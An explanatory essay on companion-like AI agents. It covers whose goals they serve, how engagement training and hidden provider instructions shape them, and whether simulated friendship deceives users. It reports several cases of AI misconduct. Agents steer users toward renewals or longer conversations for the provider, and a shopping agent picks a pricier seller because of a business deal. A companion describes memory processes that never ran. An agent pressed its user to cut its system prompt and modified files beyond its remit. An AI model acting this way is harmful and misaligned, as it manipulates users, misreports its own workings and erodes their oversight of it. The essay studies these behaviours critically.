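# Persuasion by companion-like AI agents that serve a provider, and the ethics of whose goals they pursue

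## What a provider's companion is, and whose goals it can serve

An AI companion is a program that holds open-ended conversations with a person and comes to partly fill the role of a friend, partner or confidant. Some companies sell programs for this purpose. Replika, which the company Luka released in 2017, offers a "friend" for free and a "partner" or "spouse" to people who pay. Other programs come to fill the role without being advertised for it. For example, a man who first used ChatGPT to fix his spreadsheets may, a year later, be telling it about his divorce. The term *companion-like agent* covers both kinds of program, because influence depends on how the user experiences the system, whatever the company calls it.

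A relationship with a companion agent has three parties: the user, the agent, and the provider, meaning the company that builds, instructs, updates and earns money from the agent. Only the user and the agent appear in the conversation. The interface hides the provider's instructions, the agent's training reflects the provider's preferences, and the agent conveys the provider's messages in the first person, under its own name. In *We need a new ethics for a world of AI agents*, Gabriel, Keeling and colleagues (2025) point out that a human–AI relationship differs from a human one because it "always involves at least one third party", the developer, whose goals may or may not match the user's.

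Hidden third parties are common in commerce, and people usually allow for their influence. When a shop assistant recommends the extended warranty, the customer discounts the advice because the name badge shows who pays the assistant. A companion-like agent often gives the opposite cue. It may have a name, a history with the user, and stories about what it did that afternoon, which create *perceived independence*, the user's impression that the agent has an identity and preferences apart from the company. A user with that impression has less reason to discount the agent's advice.

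Whose goals a companion serves matters once it persuades its user. Persuasion here means only changing what someone believes or does by communicating with them, so it can be welcome. A companion might persuade its user to see a doctor or to buy a more expensive subscription, and it would rely on the same trust in both cases.

### How many people have one

How common AI companionship is depends a good deal on what one counts. Gallup and the Boston Children's Digital Wellness Lab surveyed more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Of these, 33% had used AI as a companion and 68% had asked it for advice, according to Gault's (2026) report for 404 Media, *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. About 93% had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone without one had used AI as a companion, more than three quarters of those with an AI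 companion also had such a friendship. The young people who used AI as a friend were lonelier, but Gallup's researchers could not tell whether loneliness had led them to the AI, the AI had made them lonelier, or something else explained both.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, classes 27% of American adults who use the internet as "AI companion users". This category is wide because it includes anyone who had used a language model for amusement in the past six months. Amusement was the most common of the social purposes (66%), far ahead of loneliness (20%) and romantic chat (9%). The share who considered their chatbot a friend is probably more useful. It was 31% of the group, or roughly 8% of internet-using adults. That estimate is imprecise because the survey had a sample of 1,000 and a margin of error of 3.68 points (Rainie and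 Husser, 2026).

The same survey is the best reason to include general assistants in the definition, because 83% of these users had used ChatGPT and only 8% had used Character.AI, an app built around invented characters. Some had also noticed that the agent might have an agenda, with 27% saying their bot at times wants to keep them talking. One respondent wrote that AI doesn't care about them but is good at creating the feeling that it does, and added, "That's what it is paid to do," although the payment goes to the provider.

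Companionship makes up a small share of AI use if one counts messages instead of people. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, cite a classification of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations in which relationships and personal reflection made up 1.9% of messages. Both counts can be right if many people confide in an assistant now and then but use it mostly for work. Zhao and colleagues also found that this work use may have social effects. They asked 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants, for one day in the control group and fourteen days in the treatment group. Loneliness fell in the treatment group relative to the control group (β = −0.10, p = 0.03), and it was still lower two weeks after people had gone back to using AI. People in the treatment group also saw more people in person, partly because they asked others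 for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. The effect on loneliness is small and the statistical evidence for it is moderate, but it suggests that an assistant can replace some human company even for people who don't treat it as a companion.

### From ELIZA to agents with memory

People confided in machines long before the machines could converse well. ELIZA, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at MIT in the 1960s, imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's own sentences back into questions, and some users found the counselling believable. PARRY, a program from 1971, tracked its "fear" and "anger" as numbers that changed during a conversation, and used them to choose its next reply. Wilks (2010), in *Is a Companion a distinctive kind of relationship with a machine?*, remarks that such programs had essentially no memory or knowledge. They were also academic experiments, not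 subscription products.

By the 2000s researchers were building machines designed to form relationships with people. Laura, an on-screen adviser, coached people on fitness, and Paro, a robot seal, kept elderly people company. Sherry Turkle of MIT called these machines relational artefacts and observed that they impressed people by being sociable, whereas earlier AI was meant to impress them with its intelligence.

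*Close Engagements with Artificial Companions* (Peltu and Wilks, 2008) summarises a forum in Oxford in October 2007, where computer scientists and social scientists discussed the future of artificial companions. Much of that discussion holds up. Will Lowe thought a companion could help its owner put long-term interests ahead of short-term ease, for example by sticking to a diet or finishing a course of antibiotics. He also worried that a companion might do this so persistently that it took the spontaneity out of life, or that a state or organisation might impose one with bad intent. Joanna Bryson argued that people should regard companions as slaves, since "we determine their goals and desires". Her "we" covers both the machine's owner and the firm that designed it, which was natural when people expected to buy companions outright. The forum also considered companions that people wouldn't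 buy. Its list of policy issues includes a supermarket that gives lonely and bored customers free, simple companions to chat with about shopping, and collects their personal information through those chats.

Yorick Wilks, who had organised the forum, edited a volume of essays from it in 2010, *Close Engagements with Artificial Companions*. Masthoff (2011), reviewing the volume, complained that the contributors did not agree on what a companion was, or even on whether it needed to hold a conversation. One contributor, Stephen Pulman, listed "being independent" among the necessary conditions. Wilks's own definition, in his paper of the same year, is more relevant here. A companion belongs to a particular individual, its "principal user", about whom it knows a great deal "and whose interests it serves". His half-serious model was the Victorian lady's companion: discreet, cheerful, trustworthy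 and aware of her place. The lady or her family paid for the companion's keep, so the person she served and the person paying were on the same side.

Replika departed from that arrangement on a large scale. Its maker, Luka, kept the software on its own servers, charged for closer forms of relationship, and had more than 40 million users by 2025. Newer agents add memory that can span months or years, and tools for acting in the world. Gabriel and colleagues imagine agents that buy the user a birthday present or attend a graduation through smart glasses. Such an agent has more shared history to appeal to and can spend money.

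### The principal-agent problem

In economics, a *principal* delegates a task to an *agent*, who may not do what the principal would want. Suppose a landlord pays a letting agent for each lease she gets signed. He wants a good tenant, but she wants to sign any tenant quickly. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, explains how gaps in information make this hard to fix. The landlord cannot watch whether she checks references (hidden action), and he could not tell how competent she was before hiring her (hidden information). Even if he sees her neglect part of the job, he may be unable to prove it to a court. If both sides knew everything, he could in theory write a contract that made her serve him despite their different interests. Conversely, two people who want the same thing can still fail each other when one of them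 lacks information.

LaCroix then applies the framework to AI, with one change. A letting agent has her own interests, but an AI agent, on his account, "has no inherent values", only objectives that people have programmed. Problems therefore come from objectives that capture the principal's aims badly, from poor information, or from several principals wanting different things. An agent can do exactly what one principal intends, while that principal sees everything it does, and still fail another completely.

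That last case is the worrying one for companions. A companion-like agent might faithfully serve someone other than its user, whereas the usual fear is that an agent will serve itself. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the agentic loyalty problem. In their example, a user wants an item for under $500. The shopping agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The user may never learn that she paid $25 more than she had to. A human agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty, which is part of the *fiduciary duty* to put the principal's interests first.

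But the user may not be the principal. In law, a person becomes a principal when she agrees that another will act on her behalf and under her control, and the other consents. Software cannot consent, but *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of the legal literature, describes a proposal for identifying the principal anyway, by asking who is involved, who supervises, and who can directly control what the agent does. By that test, Mara, the user in the example below, has some claim to be the principal because she makes the requests, but her provider has a much stronger claim because it can rewrite the agent overnight.

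The standard remedies are also hard to apply to AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that monitoring may fail against agents that operate at great speed and scale, and that it is unclear how to impose a fine or a social sanction on an AI system. One can still fine the provider, which is a reason to be precise about how the provider's goals get into the agent.

### How a provider's goals get into the agent

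The most direct way for a provider to give a companion goals is to write them in a *system prompt*, instructions that come before everything the user types and that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai note that OpenAI's published rules, as of February 2025, required its models to follow the platform first, then the developer who builds on it, then the user. In the same document, OpenAI approved of an assistant that declines to discuss a competitor's product and offers to describe its own seller's similar ones. That seems fine for a shop's chatbot but less so for something the user regards as a friend, even though the two cases are technically identical.

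Training rewards are less visible, because nobody has to write the goal as a sentence. During training, developers score an agent's replies and adjust the model so that high-scoring replies become more likely. *Human-centric Dialog Training via Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes several such scores. One of them rewards long conversations: in a conversation of N turns, the reply at turn n earns

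γ^(N−n) · N

where γ is a discount factor below 1. With γ at 0.9, a reply one turn before the end earns 18 points in a twenty-turn conversation and 9 in a ten-turn one. Another score counted signs of laughter in the user's messages, such as "ha" and "lol", and the bots that trained on it turned out "extremely supportive and cheerful". No one had specified that personality. It was what got laughs.

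Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, applied the idea to a commercial product, the companion app Chai. They used signals from real conversations to train a second model to predict how engaging a reply would be, then used it to reject low-scoring replies before the user saw them. In tests on groups of 10,000 new users, conversations grew by up to 70% and *retention*, the share of users who come back, by more than 30%. The chatbot was tiny by current standards. The results measure *engagement*, or how much people use the product, and leave open whether users were glad of the extra time. They do show that a provider can get an agent that keeps people talking without ever instructing it to, and may truthfully say it gave no such instruction.

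The provider also controls the product settings around the model, including the agent's voice and face, the reminders on the user's phone, the number of free messages, and what the agent remembers and for how long. Replika's price list is one such setting, and it makes romance a paid feature. Users can choose some settings, but only from the options the provider offers. In the Elon survey, 28% had told their bot how to treat them and 19% had given it a name.

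Finally, a provider can change the agent after the bond has formed. In February 2023 Italy's data protection authority barred Replika from using people's data, citing risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable users. Within days Luka removed erotic conversation from the app. Gabriel and colleagues recount that the update also changed the underlying language model. They write that many users were reportedly devastated, and that one compared the result to a partner being "lobotomized". Luka later restored the feature for people who had joined before February 2023. Luka seems to have removed it more for legal safety than out of greed, and many people would call the change an improvement, but users had no say in it.

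### Mara, Ren and the renewal

A hypothetical case illustrates the conflict. Mara has talked to Ren, a paid companion app, most evenings for some months. Ren has a personality, remembers her colleagues' names, and talks about its own days. Late one evening, Mara writes that she is going to bed and asks whether to renew her subscription, which is about to run out.

| | Now | Over years |
| --- | --- | --- |
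| Mara | To sleep, and to save the money | To have more human friends |
| The provider | The renewal | A customer who stays |
| Ren, as a character | To keep talking with Mara | To go on being her friend |

Ren could answer that she should sleep and decide tomorrow, perhaps after checking how often she has used the app. It could give an even-handed account of what the subscription costs and what she seems to get from it. Or it could say that it had been looking forward to telling her about its day, and that it would hate for the two of them to stop. A current model can easily write any of these replies, and the provider has four ways to make one more likely than the others.

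The goals in different rows do not always conflict. A provider that wants to keep Mara as a customer for years may benefit from letting her sleep. Mara's own goals could also conflict across the two columns, if the subscription she would like to save on is helping her practise the conversations that lead to friends. The sharpest conflict is probably in the right-hand column, where her success in finding human company might end her need for Ren.

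Ren's row needs the most care because "Ren's own goals" could mean several things. The table lists the goals Ren has as a character, much as a character in a novel might want to get married. These goals are real features of the story, and someone at the company wrote them or approved the process that produced them. The phrase could also mean the outcomes that the underlying system's replies tend to bring about because of its training, which can differ from what anybody intended. For example, if engineers rewarded long conversations, the system may steer Mara towards another twenty minutes of chat at midnight, even if the character expresses concern for her sleep and the provider's managers would, if asked, prefer a rested customer.

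Wilks looked for something stronger, "goals of its own", and his best candidate was a companion that calls a doctor when its user stops responding. No one tells it to make that particular call, but it acts on a permanent goal that a designer put in its memory. A further question is whether Ren has interests that count morally, as a person's or an animal's do. That would require Ren to be a subject for whom things can go well or badly, and philosophers of mind disagree about whether an AI can be one. Even if Ren were, Mara would have no particular reason to take its wish for a renewal at face value, since the company that collects the fee also shaped the wish.

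## How an agent comes to seem a companion with a life of its own

A language model does nothing between messages. It produces text only when a program calls it, and it keeps nothing from one call to the next unless the program supplies it again. So for Ren to have an afternoon to describe, a developer has to write software around the model that creates one.

Feng, Xiao and Shen (2026), in *A Life of Its Own*, studied how developers make agents seem like companions with lives of their own. They read the code, prompts and documentation of twelve open-source projects: four companions, four assistants, three reusable components, and one system that its makers present as both companion and assistant. They also interviewed ten people who had built or modified companions for themselves. The assistants serve as a comparison because they have much the same parts as the companions. Where a companion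 uses a part differently, the reason is probably its relationship with the user.

### Building the impression

A companion starts with a persona: a name, a role and a manner of speaking. The program includes this persona in every call to the model. Current models can adopt almost any persona on request, but Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) that this flexibility can hinder a stable relationship. Some users stop seeing an individual when the personality becomes inconsistent. A persona can still change slowly. Pulse, one of the four companions, stores separate records about the agent, the user and their relationship. Its prompt encourages the model to revise any record that has not changed for 30 days, with more emphasis on growth after 90. Disagreement also seems to make a companion more convincing as an individual. *Large Language Lovers*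 (2026), a study of people in relationships with AI companions, reports that users saw more agency in companions that expressed diverging opinions.

Memory can also make an agent seem like a companion. The program stores records of past conversations, retrieves some of them when the user returns, and adds them to the prompt. For *Before Bringing It Up*, Guo, He and Quan (2026) interviewed users about moments when this worked. One liked being asked "Has the jasmine batch you made last time dried yet?", which picked up a shared activity without announcing that the agent remembered it. Another said that when a companion remembers on its own, "It feels like he is a real person." In the survey for *Large Language Lovers*, platform improvements such as larger memory limits were associated with deeper relationships and more perceived autonomy, so a company's upgrade can make the agent seem more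 independent of the company.

Companions and assistants tend to differ in what they store. GAIA, an assistant, treats only the user's statements as evidence about the user, so that the model's guesses aren't later treated as facts. Miru, a companion, also stores impressions that the model forms from the dialogue. A companion built like Miru could store the impression that Mara is afraid of her manager, though she never said so and nobody asked her whether it was true. The divide isn't strict, since the companion N.E.K.O records the user's corrections and the assistant Sentient keeps facts about health and relationships.

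The third part is a timer, which developers call a heartbeat. It runs the model at intervals when the user has sent nothing. Pulse's heartbeat prompts the model to select exploration, creation, outreach or rest.

If the model chooses to reach out, the user gets a message she didn't ask for. Assistants send one only for a practical reason. GAIA acts on its own only for explicit reminders and tracked tasks, and Sentient has a model judge whether a suggestion is worth the interruption. Companions can send one for the sake of the relationship alone. Under Miru's prompt, a quiet user may be holding back, one who stays away for long may have grown cold, and a long silence is grounds for a light greeting. As Feng and colleagues point out, the user can dismiss an unwanted reminder as unhelpful, but a "thinking of you" message was never meant to be helpful, so declining it may feel like rebuffing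 someone.

Finally, the program can record what the agent "did" in the meantime. Suppose the user stays away for an afternoon. Sentient may use the time to merge duplicate records about her and resolve contradictions between them. Pulse saves an episode in the agent's own history, with a short note, even if the model chose to rest, and later wake-ups receive that note. Technically the two systems do nearly the same thing, which is to wake the model and save the result. One edits the user's file and the other writes the agent's biography. (Some diaries have no effect at all. An add-on called dylan-heartbeat writes entries about the times it sent no message, and Feng and colleagues found no code that ever shows them to the model again.)

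When such notes come up in conversation, the agent appears to have been doing things during the day. Users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) describe companions that also place themselves in the user's physical world. One would "come home with earrings, a pair of shoes, or other little gifts". Another told its user, "I did not want you to merely 'believe' that I existed." A third user said he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt she existed.

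### Whether a refusal holds

An agent that can start conversations raises the question of what happens when the user says no. Here Feng and colleagues found that a refusal binds the agent only where code enforces it, and the projects varied widely:

| System | What follows a refusal | What makes it hold |
| --- | --- | --- |
| N.E.K.O (companion) | After the user declines a mini-game, the next invitation waits longer | Code |
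| Leon (assistant) | Similar suggestions become rarer | Code, once a model has judged that the reply was a refusal |
| GAIA (assistant) | The prompt asks the model not to repeat the offer | The model's compliance |
| Miru (companion) | The user's response to outreach goes into the record of the relationship | No fixed rule; the model interprets the record |

The strong and weak designs don't correspond neatly to assistants and companions. It also matters whether a system sends messages by default. dylan-heartbeat normally sends anything the model writes to the user's phone unless the model outputs a specific marker for staying silent, so the system may be working as designed when it sends an unwanted message.

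All these arrangements look the same in conversation. If Mara asks Ren to stop mentioning the renewal and Ren agrees warmly, she can't tell whether a rule now blocks the subject, the model has merely received an instruction, or nothing has changed except a note about how she reacts to being asked.

Feng and colleagues read the projects' code without running it, so their findings describe how the systems are set up, but a model may not follow its prompt. They also didn't inspect any commercial systems, because companies such as Luka don't publish their code. Commercial companions could be better than these projects, since companies have lawyers and a reputation to protect, which hobbyists mostly lack. They could also be worse, since a company's revenue depends on users continuing to send messages.

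### Knowing about the timer

The ten builders still felt that their agents made choices of their own, even though they could explain the mechanisms behind this impression. Nine had set up their agents to send messages first, and seven had given them diaries, mood logs or similar records that the agents wrote about themselves.

In the clearest case, a woman had once mentioned in passing that she regretted never attending a certain school. After a scheduled wake-up, her agent searched the school's website. She was moved, and the interviewers asked whether knowing that a program had triggered it changed her feelings. She said no, explaining that "waking him up was programmed", but what he then wanted to do was "something he decided at that moment". Feng and colleagues conclude that people see an agent as autonomous exactly where its configuration leaves a decision to the model.

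Her answer is partly right, since nobody had told the agent to look up that school. But a choice that nobody specified can still reflect whoever trained the model, as with the bots that became cheerful because cheerfulness got laughs. This matters a lot for whose goals a companion serves, because the user credits the agent with an open choice when the provider's training has already made some choices much more likely than others.

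The impression also changed what these women did. One built a "desire system", a file for wishes her agent might never be able to fulfil. The woman with the school connected an email account so that her agent could write to pen pals and "perhaps keep some things private from me". A third deleted much of her system prompt at the "strong suggestion" of her agent, which had complained that the prompt was too controlling. They still kept some authority. One required confirmation before any spending, and another cut her agent's permissions to read-only, though only after it had modified files on her computer and broken its own messaging connection.

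The sample was small and unusual. All ten participants were women aged 19 to 37, nine described their agents as romantic partners, and the researchers recruited them through public posts on one social media platform. Nobody checked their accounts of their own systems. People who post about an AI partner are presumably those most inclined to see a mind in one, so the interviews show that someone can understand how an agent works and still have that impression, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens. Still, Mara is in a weaker position than any of these women, because they set their agents' timers themselves and she has never seen Ren's.

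### Checking a companion's account of itself

Companions also make claims about their own workings, such as "I remember", "I know you" or "talking with you has changed me". Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested whether anything in the system backed such claims. They built a companion called Lita and ran it for about a month on the office chat of nine colleagues in Japan. They then compared Lita's descriptions of itself, the colleagues' opinions of those descriptions, and the logs and source code.

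Lita had a store of facts about each user, a model of each user's habits, and a first-person narrative of how Lita itself was changing. In the habit model and the narrative, a new observation that resembled an old one was supposed to merge with it and raise its confidence score, which started at 0.3. But no entries ever merged, and all 586 stayed at 0.3. The program tested for resemblance by splitting entries at the spaces and looking for at least three words in common. The entries were in Japanese, which doesn't put spaces between words, so the program treated each one as a single word.

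Because every score was tied, the program discarded the oldest entries when a store filled up. It discarded 73.6% of its observations about users' habits, and the losses were greatest for the people who talked most. It kept 12 of 61 observations about the most talkative participant and 10 of 15 about the least talkative.

The nine colleagues could not see any of this. On average they rated Lita's memory of past conversations at 67% of the scale, which was fair, since the store of facts had kept all 253 of them. They rated its understanding of their interests at 50%, although the mechanism meant to build that understanding had never run. Still, only one of the nine agreed that Lita was changing and growing through its conversations, and six described it as someone they didn't really know yet.

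Ikeda and Ishikawa suggest that users can check a claim when the evidence is in the agent's behaviour or their own experience. When the evidence is inside the system, users notice a detail the agent recalls but not the hundreds it has dropped, so they trust the whole memory because part of it works. This is plausible, but their data can't establish it. The questionnaire was anonymous, so ratings couldn't be matched to individual users' logs, and seven of the nine users had sessions of under five minutes. The audit also covers only one bug in one home-made companion, so it would be unfair to infer that commercial companions retain as little.

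The audit does show that an agent can talk fluently about a process that never ran. Lita's own developers did not find out until about four months after the trial. With a commercial companion, the provider holds the logs, so users have to rely on the agent's own account.

### How fast the bond forms, and what keeps people coming back

In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) surveyed 303 users of Replika and Character.AI, then had 110 of them chat once a week for four weeks with a new chatbot. It had no backstory or human-like features, although its instructions began with the statement that it was an AI companion.

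After the first session, people rated the new bot much as they had rated their own companions on many measures, apparently because they carried their expectations over. In the second week, the gap between the two sets of ratings widened on 16 of 22 measures, but it began to narrow from the third week. By the fourth, ratings of the new bot's *agency*, its capacity to think, plan and act, no longer differed significantly from those of people's own companions. Ratings still differed significantly on nine measures, including how intense the bond was and whether the bot could feel anything, so people seem to see a new bot as able to act sooner than they see it as able to feel.

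Everyone in the study already had a companion, so the result shows only that such people take to a second one quickly, within three or four conversations. Of the 110 participants, 84 finished, and those who were less engaged were more likely to drop out, which could have raised the later ratings.

The survey also suggests an order of events. People who saw more agency in a companion felt more of a *parasocial* bond with it, the one-sided kind that viewers form with television presenters. Those with a stronger bond engaged more, and those who engaged more were more attached and more dependent. Hwang and colleagues tested 840 such chains, and nearly all were statistically significant, perhaps partly because people who rate their companion highly on one scale do so on the others. When they put engagement before the bond, about half the chains lost significance. This gives some support for the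 order, but these associations can't show that perceived agency causes dependence.

Two older experiments give better evidence about causes, because the researchers changed the agent and recorded what people did. The group that developed Laura, the on-screen fitness adviser, published both in 2010. People in their mid-fifties and older talked with a similar counsellor about walking, up to once a day, while pedometers counted their steps. They earned a dollar for each day they completed a conversation.

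In the first experiment, with 24 people, the counsellor either used the same wording and structure every day or varied its phrasing, the order of topics and the picture behind it. People talked to the varied version more often and were more likely to report a strong desire to continue. They also walked an estimated 848 fewer steps a day, although that difference shrank over time.

The second experiment, with 26 people, is directly relevant to perceived independence. The counsellor told stories from a human life, either as its own or as a friend's. The scripts differed in little more than the pronouns. People who heard the first-person version enjoyed the stories more and were more likely to talk to the counsellor on any given day. They did not rate it as more dishonest, though a computer character could not have lived the life it described. They again walked less than the other group.

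The samples were small, and the researchers could only guess why people took fewer steps. People may have taken a more entertaining counsellor less seriously, or identical phrasing may have helped them form a habit. Giving the agent a life story brought people back more often but didn't help them do what the program was for. A provider that judged the agent by the number of visits would have counted both changes as successes.

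### From bond to influence

None of this yet shows that Mara will do what Ren suggests. Together, these works point to a path from bond to influence through what the user discloses, how much she trusts the agent, whether she feels she owes it something, and when and how often it asks. Some of these steps have much better support than others.

**Disclosure** has the best support. Guo and colleagues cite a three-week study in which users disclosed more deeply to a chatbot that disclosed things about itself. So when Ren tells Mara about its invented day, she may well confide something real in return. On this evidence, it is conjecture that a provider's agent then uses what she confides to persuade her.

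Researchers have also observed **trust**, at least in an adviser. In a month-long trial of Laura with 101 people, mostly young adults, those whose version included social chat and empathy rated their working relationship with it higher than those whose version did not. The difference appeared within a week and lasted to the end, and Guo and colleagues list trust among the things such relationship-building can affect. However, participants did not have significantly more conversations with the warmer version. Experiments on persuasion bear more directly on whether trust in a companion carries over to its advice about a purchase.

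Some devoted users feel **obligations** to their agents. Leibo and colleagues argue that memory, a stable persona and signs of vulnerability, such as an agent's need to "rest", trigger the norms that people apply to friends and dependants, and that someone can exploit the resulting sense of obligation. They argue from human social habits and ran no experiment. But Ikeda and Ishikawa cite earlier research in which Replika users felt they had to attend to the chatbot's needs. The woman who set up the pen-pal account called the work "really exhausting" but did not regret it, even though her agent used the account only a few times. How common the feeling is, and whether it sells subscriptions, remains conjecture. Ren's line about hating for the two of them to stop would rest on the assumption that it does sell them.

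The tools an agent needs to **choose when to write** already exist. A heartbeat lets it write at any hour, memory holds what the user said last week, and half of the builders in the interviews had given their agents some way of monitoring the builder's activity or surroundings. It is less evident that agents choose the moment well. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees got an "are you okay?" while happily singing karaoke, two days after a low mood. Lita's program generated 57,038 candidate thoughts and sent 441 of them, and only 22% of its unprompted messages drew a reply within an hour, compared with 73% of its answers. These are small systems, though, and nobody had tuned them for sales. A provider with millions of conversations could learn when a renewal message works best, much as the makers of Chai learned which replies kept people talking, but on this evidence it is conjecture that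 a provider does this to companion users.

The evidence that **repetition** deepens a user's bond with an agent is mixed. Hwang and colleagues' participants warmed to the new bot over the weeks, but the older adults enjoyed the counsellor's stories less over time, probably because it had few to tell. These studies don't test the conjecture that repeated requests gradually overcome a user's reluctance, because the participants were getting used to an agent, not being asked again for something they had refused. Repeated requests are also the step that a provider could most easily rule out, by writing a waiting period into the code.

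## The view that the companionship is itself a deception

A waiting period would stop Ren from asking about the renewal every night, but it would not satisfy critics who object to the friendship itself. They think it is wrong to influence someone through simulated friendship even if it benefits her, for example if Ren persuaded Mara to go to bed.

The objection goes back to ELIZA, an early chatbot. Joseph Weizenbaum came to regard his students' relationships with the program as immoral because it could neither understand what they confided nor care about them. Turkle (2007), in *Authenticity in the age of digital companions*, recalls teaching with him in the 1970s, when she thought ELIZA no more threatening than an interactive diary. She later suspected that she had underestimated the students' bond with it.

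Put as an argument, the case runs roughly like this:

1. Friendship gives a person reasons to trust, because a friend cares how her life goes.
2. A companion-like agent displays the signs of friendship without the care that those signs normally indicate.
3. Trust that rests on those signs therefore lacks its ground.
4. Whoever sets up the agent and profits from that trust wrongs the user.

Defenders of this view often compare false friends to false money. Elder (2016) takes the comparison from Aristotle, who thought the victim of a false friend has more reason to complain than the victim of a forger, since the wrong "is concerned with something more valuable". The comparison also explains why a good purpose wouldn't excuse the deception, since someone who donates forged notes to a hospital has still passed them.

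Dennett (2023), in *The Problem with Counterfeit People*, gave the comparison its widest audience. He warned that artificial people would control the public by exploiting "our most irresistible fears and anxieties", and called for a ban on making them. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, found this alarmist. Dennett's main target is machines that "can pass for real", such as chatbots that say they are human. Ren does not claim to be human, so the case against Ren has to hold for a user who knows she is talking to a machine.

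### Why a friend's word counts for more

Elder asks her readers to choose between two lives, knowing that they will forget having chosen. In one, their friends are what they seem. In the other, which she names after the film *The Truman Show*, their friends are actors who will never exploit them or betray a confidence, but who don't care about them either. Both lives would feel the same to the person living them. She guesses that most people would pick the one with genuine friends. Since the actors exploit nobody, the purpose their friendship serves can't be what is wrong with it.

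One of Elder's readers objected that anyone would choose the option with something extra, in case the extra turned out to be valuable. Another pointed out that people's preferences are often mistaken. Elder answered that a preference is evidence, though not proof, and that the simplest explanation of this one is that people care whether others care about them. That seems right, but it shows only that real friendship is better than the imitation. Offering the imitation wrongs people if it is passed off as real, but their preference for real friendship doesn't show that it wrongs them otherwise.

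An example in *Honesty and Its Limits* (Nejati-Mehr, Friedl and Ward, 2026) makes the link to trust clearer. Connor notices that a draft contract gives him 17% of his partner Conny's profits, although they had agreed on 16%. Conny has no particular right to expect him to point this out if he is only her business partner, but she does if he is her friend. Similarly, Mara could expect a friend, but not a salesman, to mention that she had barely opened the app last month.

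Friends can also be poor advisers. Another of their characters, Suze, wants her friend to be happy so much that she notices only what is good in his music. So friendship supports trust in someone's goodwill much more than trust in their judgement. The argument depends only on trust in goodwill, because the worry about Ren's advice on the renewal is about goodwill.

### What stands behind the signs

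In *The March of the Robot Dogs*, Sparrow (2002) discussed AIBO, a robot dog that expressed six "emotions" by wagging its tail or changing the colour and shape of its eyes. Its maker, Sony, insisted that it was not a toy and advertised it as "a true companion with real emotions and instincts". Sparrow replied that AIBO imitated emotions without having any, so it could not share an experience with its owner or be loyal. He called such machines "ersatz companions".

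Turkle argues that the imitation works because a machine that makes eye contact or follows someone around the room pushes "Darwinian buttons". People evolved among living creatures and never had to tell real relationships from simulated ones. She argues that even cold or cruel people differ from machines because they could have responded. Her former colleague Richard was severely disabled in a car accident, and one of his carers had dragged him by his tubes. He granted that a robot would never do that, but he still preferred the carer, who "had a story" that he could find out about. This is one man's preference, and many people in his position would presumably prefer a robot.

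Sparrow's argument is about AIBO, which understood about fifty spoken commands, so it may not carry over to current models. He concedes that it would no longer hold if anyone gave a robot a real personality. Arnet (2025), in *Can an AI Be Your Friend?*, thinks that no amount of safety work will make a language model care about anyone's well-being, but he asserts this more than he argues for it. Wisdom of Crowds' *Your Friend Is Not Your Friend* avoids this question by arguing that an AI necklace sold as a friend would be a bad friend, whether or not it could be one.

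The argument is safer if it relies on signs that are false whatever goes on inside the model, such as Ren's afternoon. If Ren says it has been looking forward all day to telling Mara something, that is untrue even if the model has experiences while it runs, because it wasn't running for most of the day. The claim that Ren cares about her is harder to refute, so the case for deception is stronger against Ren's invented life than against its warmth.

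### What a user can know and still get wrong

Mara knows that Ren is an app, so it is unclear what she is deceived about. Elder's argument doesn't settle this, because it concerns lonely care-home residents at risk of cognitive disorders. One of Elder's remedies was to build robots that are unlikely to fool people, and she approved of Paro, the robot seal, because few people meet seals.

Sparrow argued that owners who know the truth but still love the robot as they would a real pet must hold mistaken beliefs "at a subconscious level". This is probably the weakest step in his case, since he infers the belief from the feeling, and people have strong feelings about characters in novels without believing at any level that they are real. He also supposed that owners who reprogrammed their AIBOs had no illusions about them. Yet most of the builders whom Feng and colleagues interviewed felt a romantic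 bond with their agents. Those bonds are about as consistent with hidden false beliefs as with the idea that such feelings need no false belief.

In something closer to an experiment, Turkle and her colleagues introduced thirty children, aged 5 to 13, to a humanoid robot called Cog in 2001. Its principal developer then spent about half an hour with each child, explaining how Cog tracked eyes and imitated movements, and showing on a screen the long list of instructions that ran it. Within minutes the children were competing for its attention again. The explanation clearly didn't change how they responded to Cog, but it is less clear that they believed anything false. They may have been playing, and as Turkle notes, seeing a scan of someone's brain doesn't stop people from relating to that person either.

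Perhaps people can have a false impression without a false belief. A straight stick looks bent in water even to people who know it is straight. The older adults in the walking study presumably knew that a computer character had no childhood, yet they talked to it more often when it told a life story as its own. A cue can evidently change what people do without convincing them of anything. But calling this deception uses the word too broadly, and whether it is wrong to influence people in this way is a question about manipulation.

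Sharkey and Sharkey (2020), in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!*, also widen the charge. They focus on the person deceived instead of the deceiver, and argue that a robot can create false beliefs that nobody intended. A provider could therefore deceive Mara without meaning to. However, they would condemn such deception only if it caused harm.

Mara may also falsely believe that Ren's opinion about the renewal is Ren's own, even if she knows that Ren is software.

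### Trust with and without a ground

Nejati-Mehr and colleagues offer a test of honesty that doesn't depend on Mara's conscious or unconscious beliefs. They count an act as honest towards someone to the extent that it gives her objective reasons to trust the other party to cooperate in whatever they are doing together. Objective reasons are roughly those that a fully informed well-wisher would consider in advising her.

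Suppose such a well-wisher had read Ren's system prompt and found an instruction to secure renewals. He would tell Mara to ignore Ren about renewals, but he might also tell her to listen when Ren says she needs sleep. This is a problem for the view that the influence is wrong whatever goals it serves, because it suggests that a user can have good reasons to rely on an agent that doesn't care about her. The third step of the argument therefore holds for trust based only on signs of care, but a user might have other good reasons to rely on a well-made companion to some extent.

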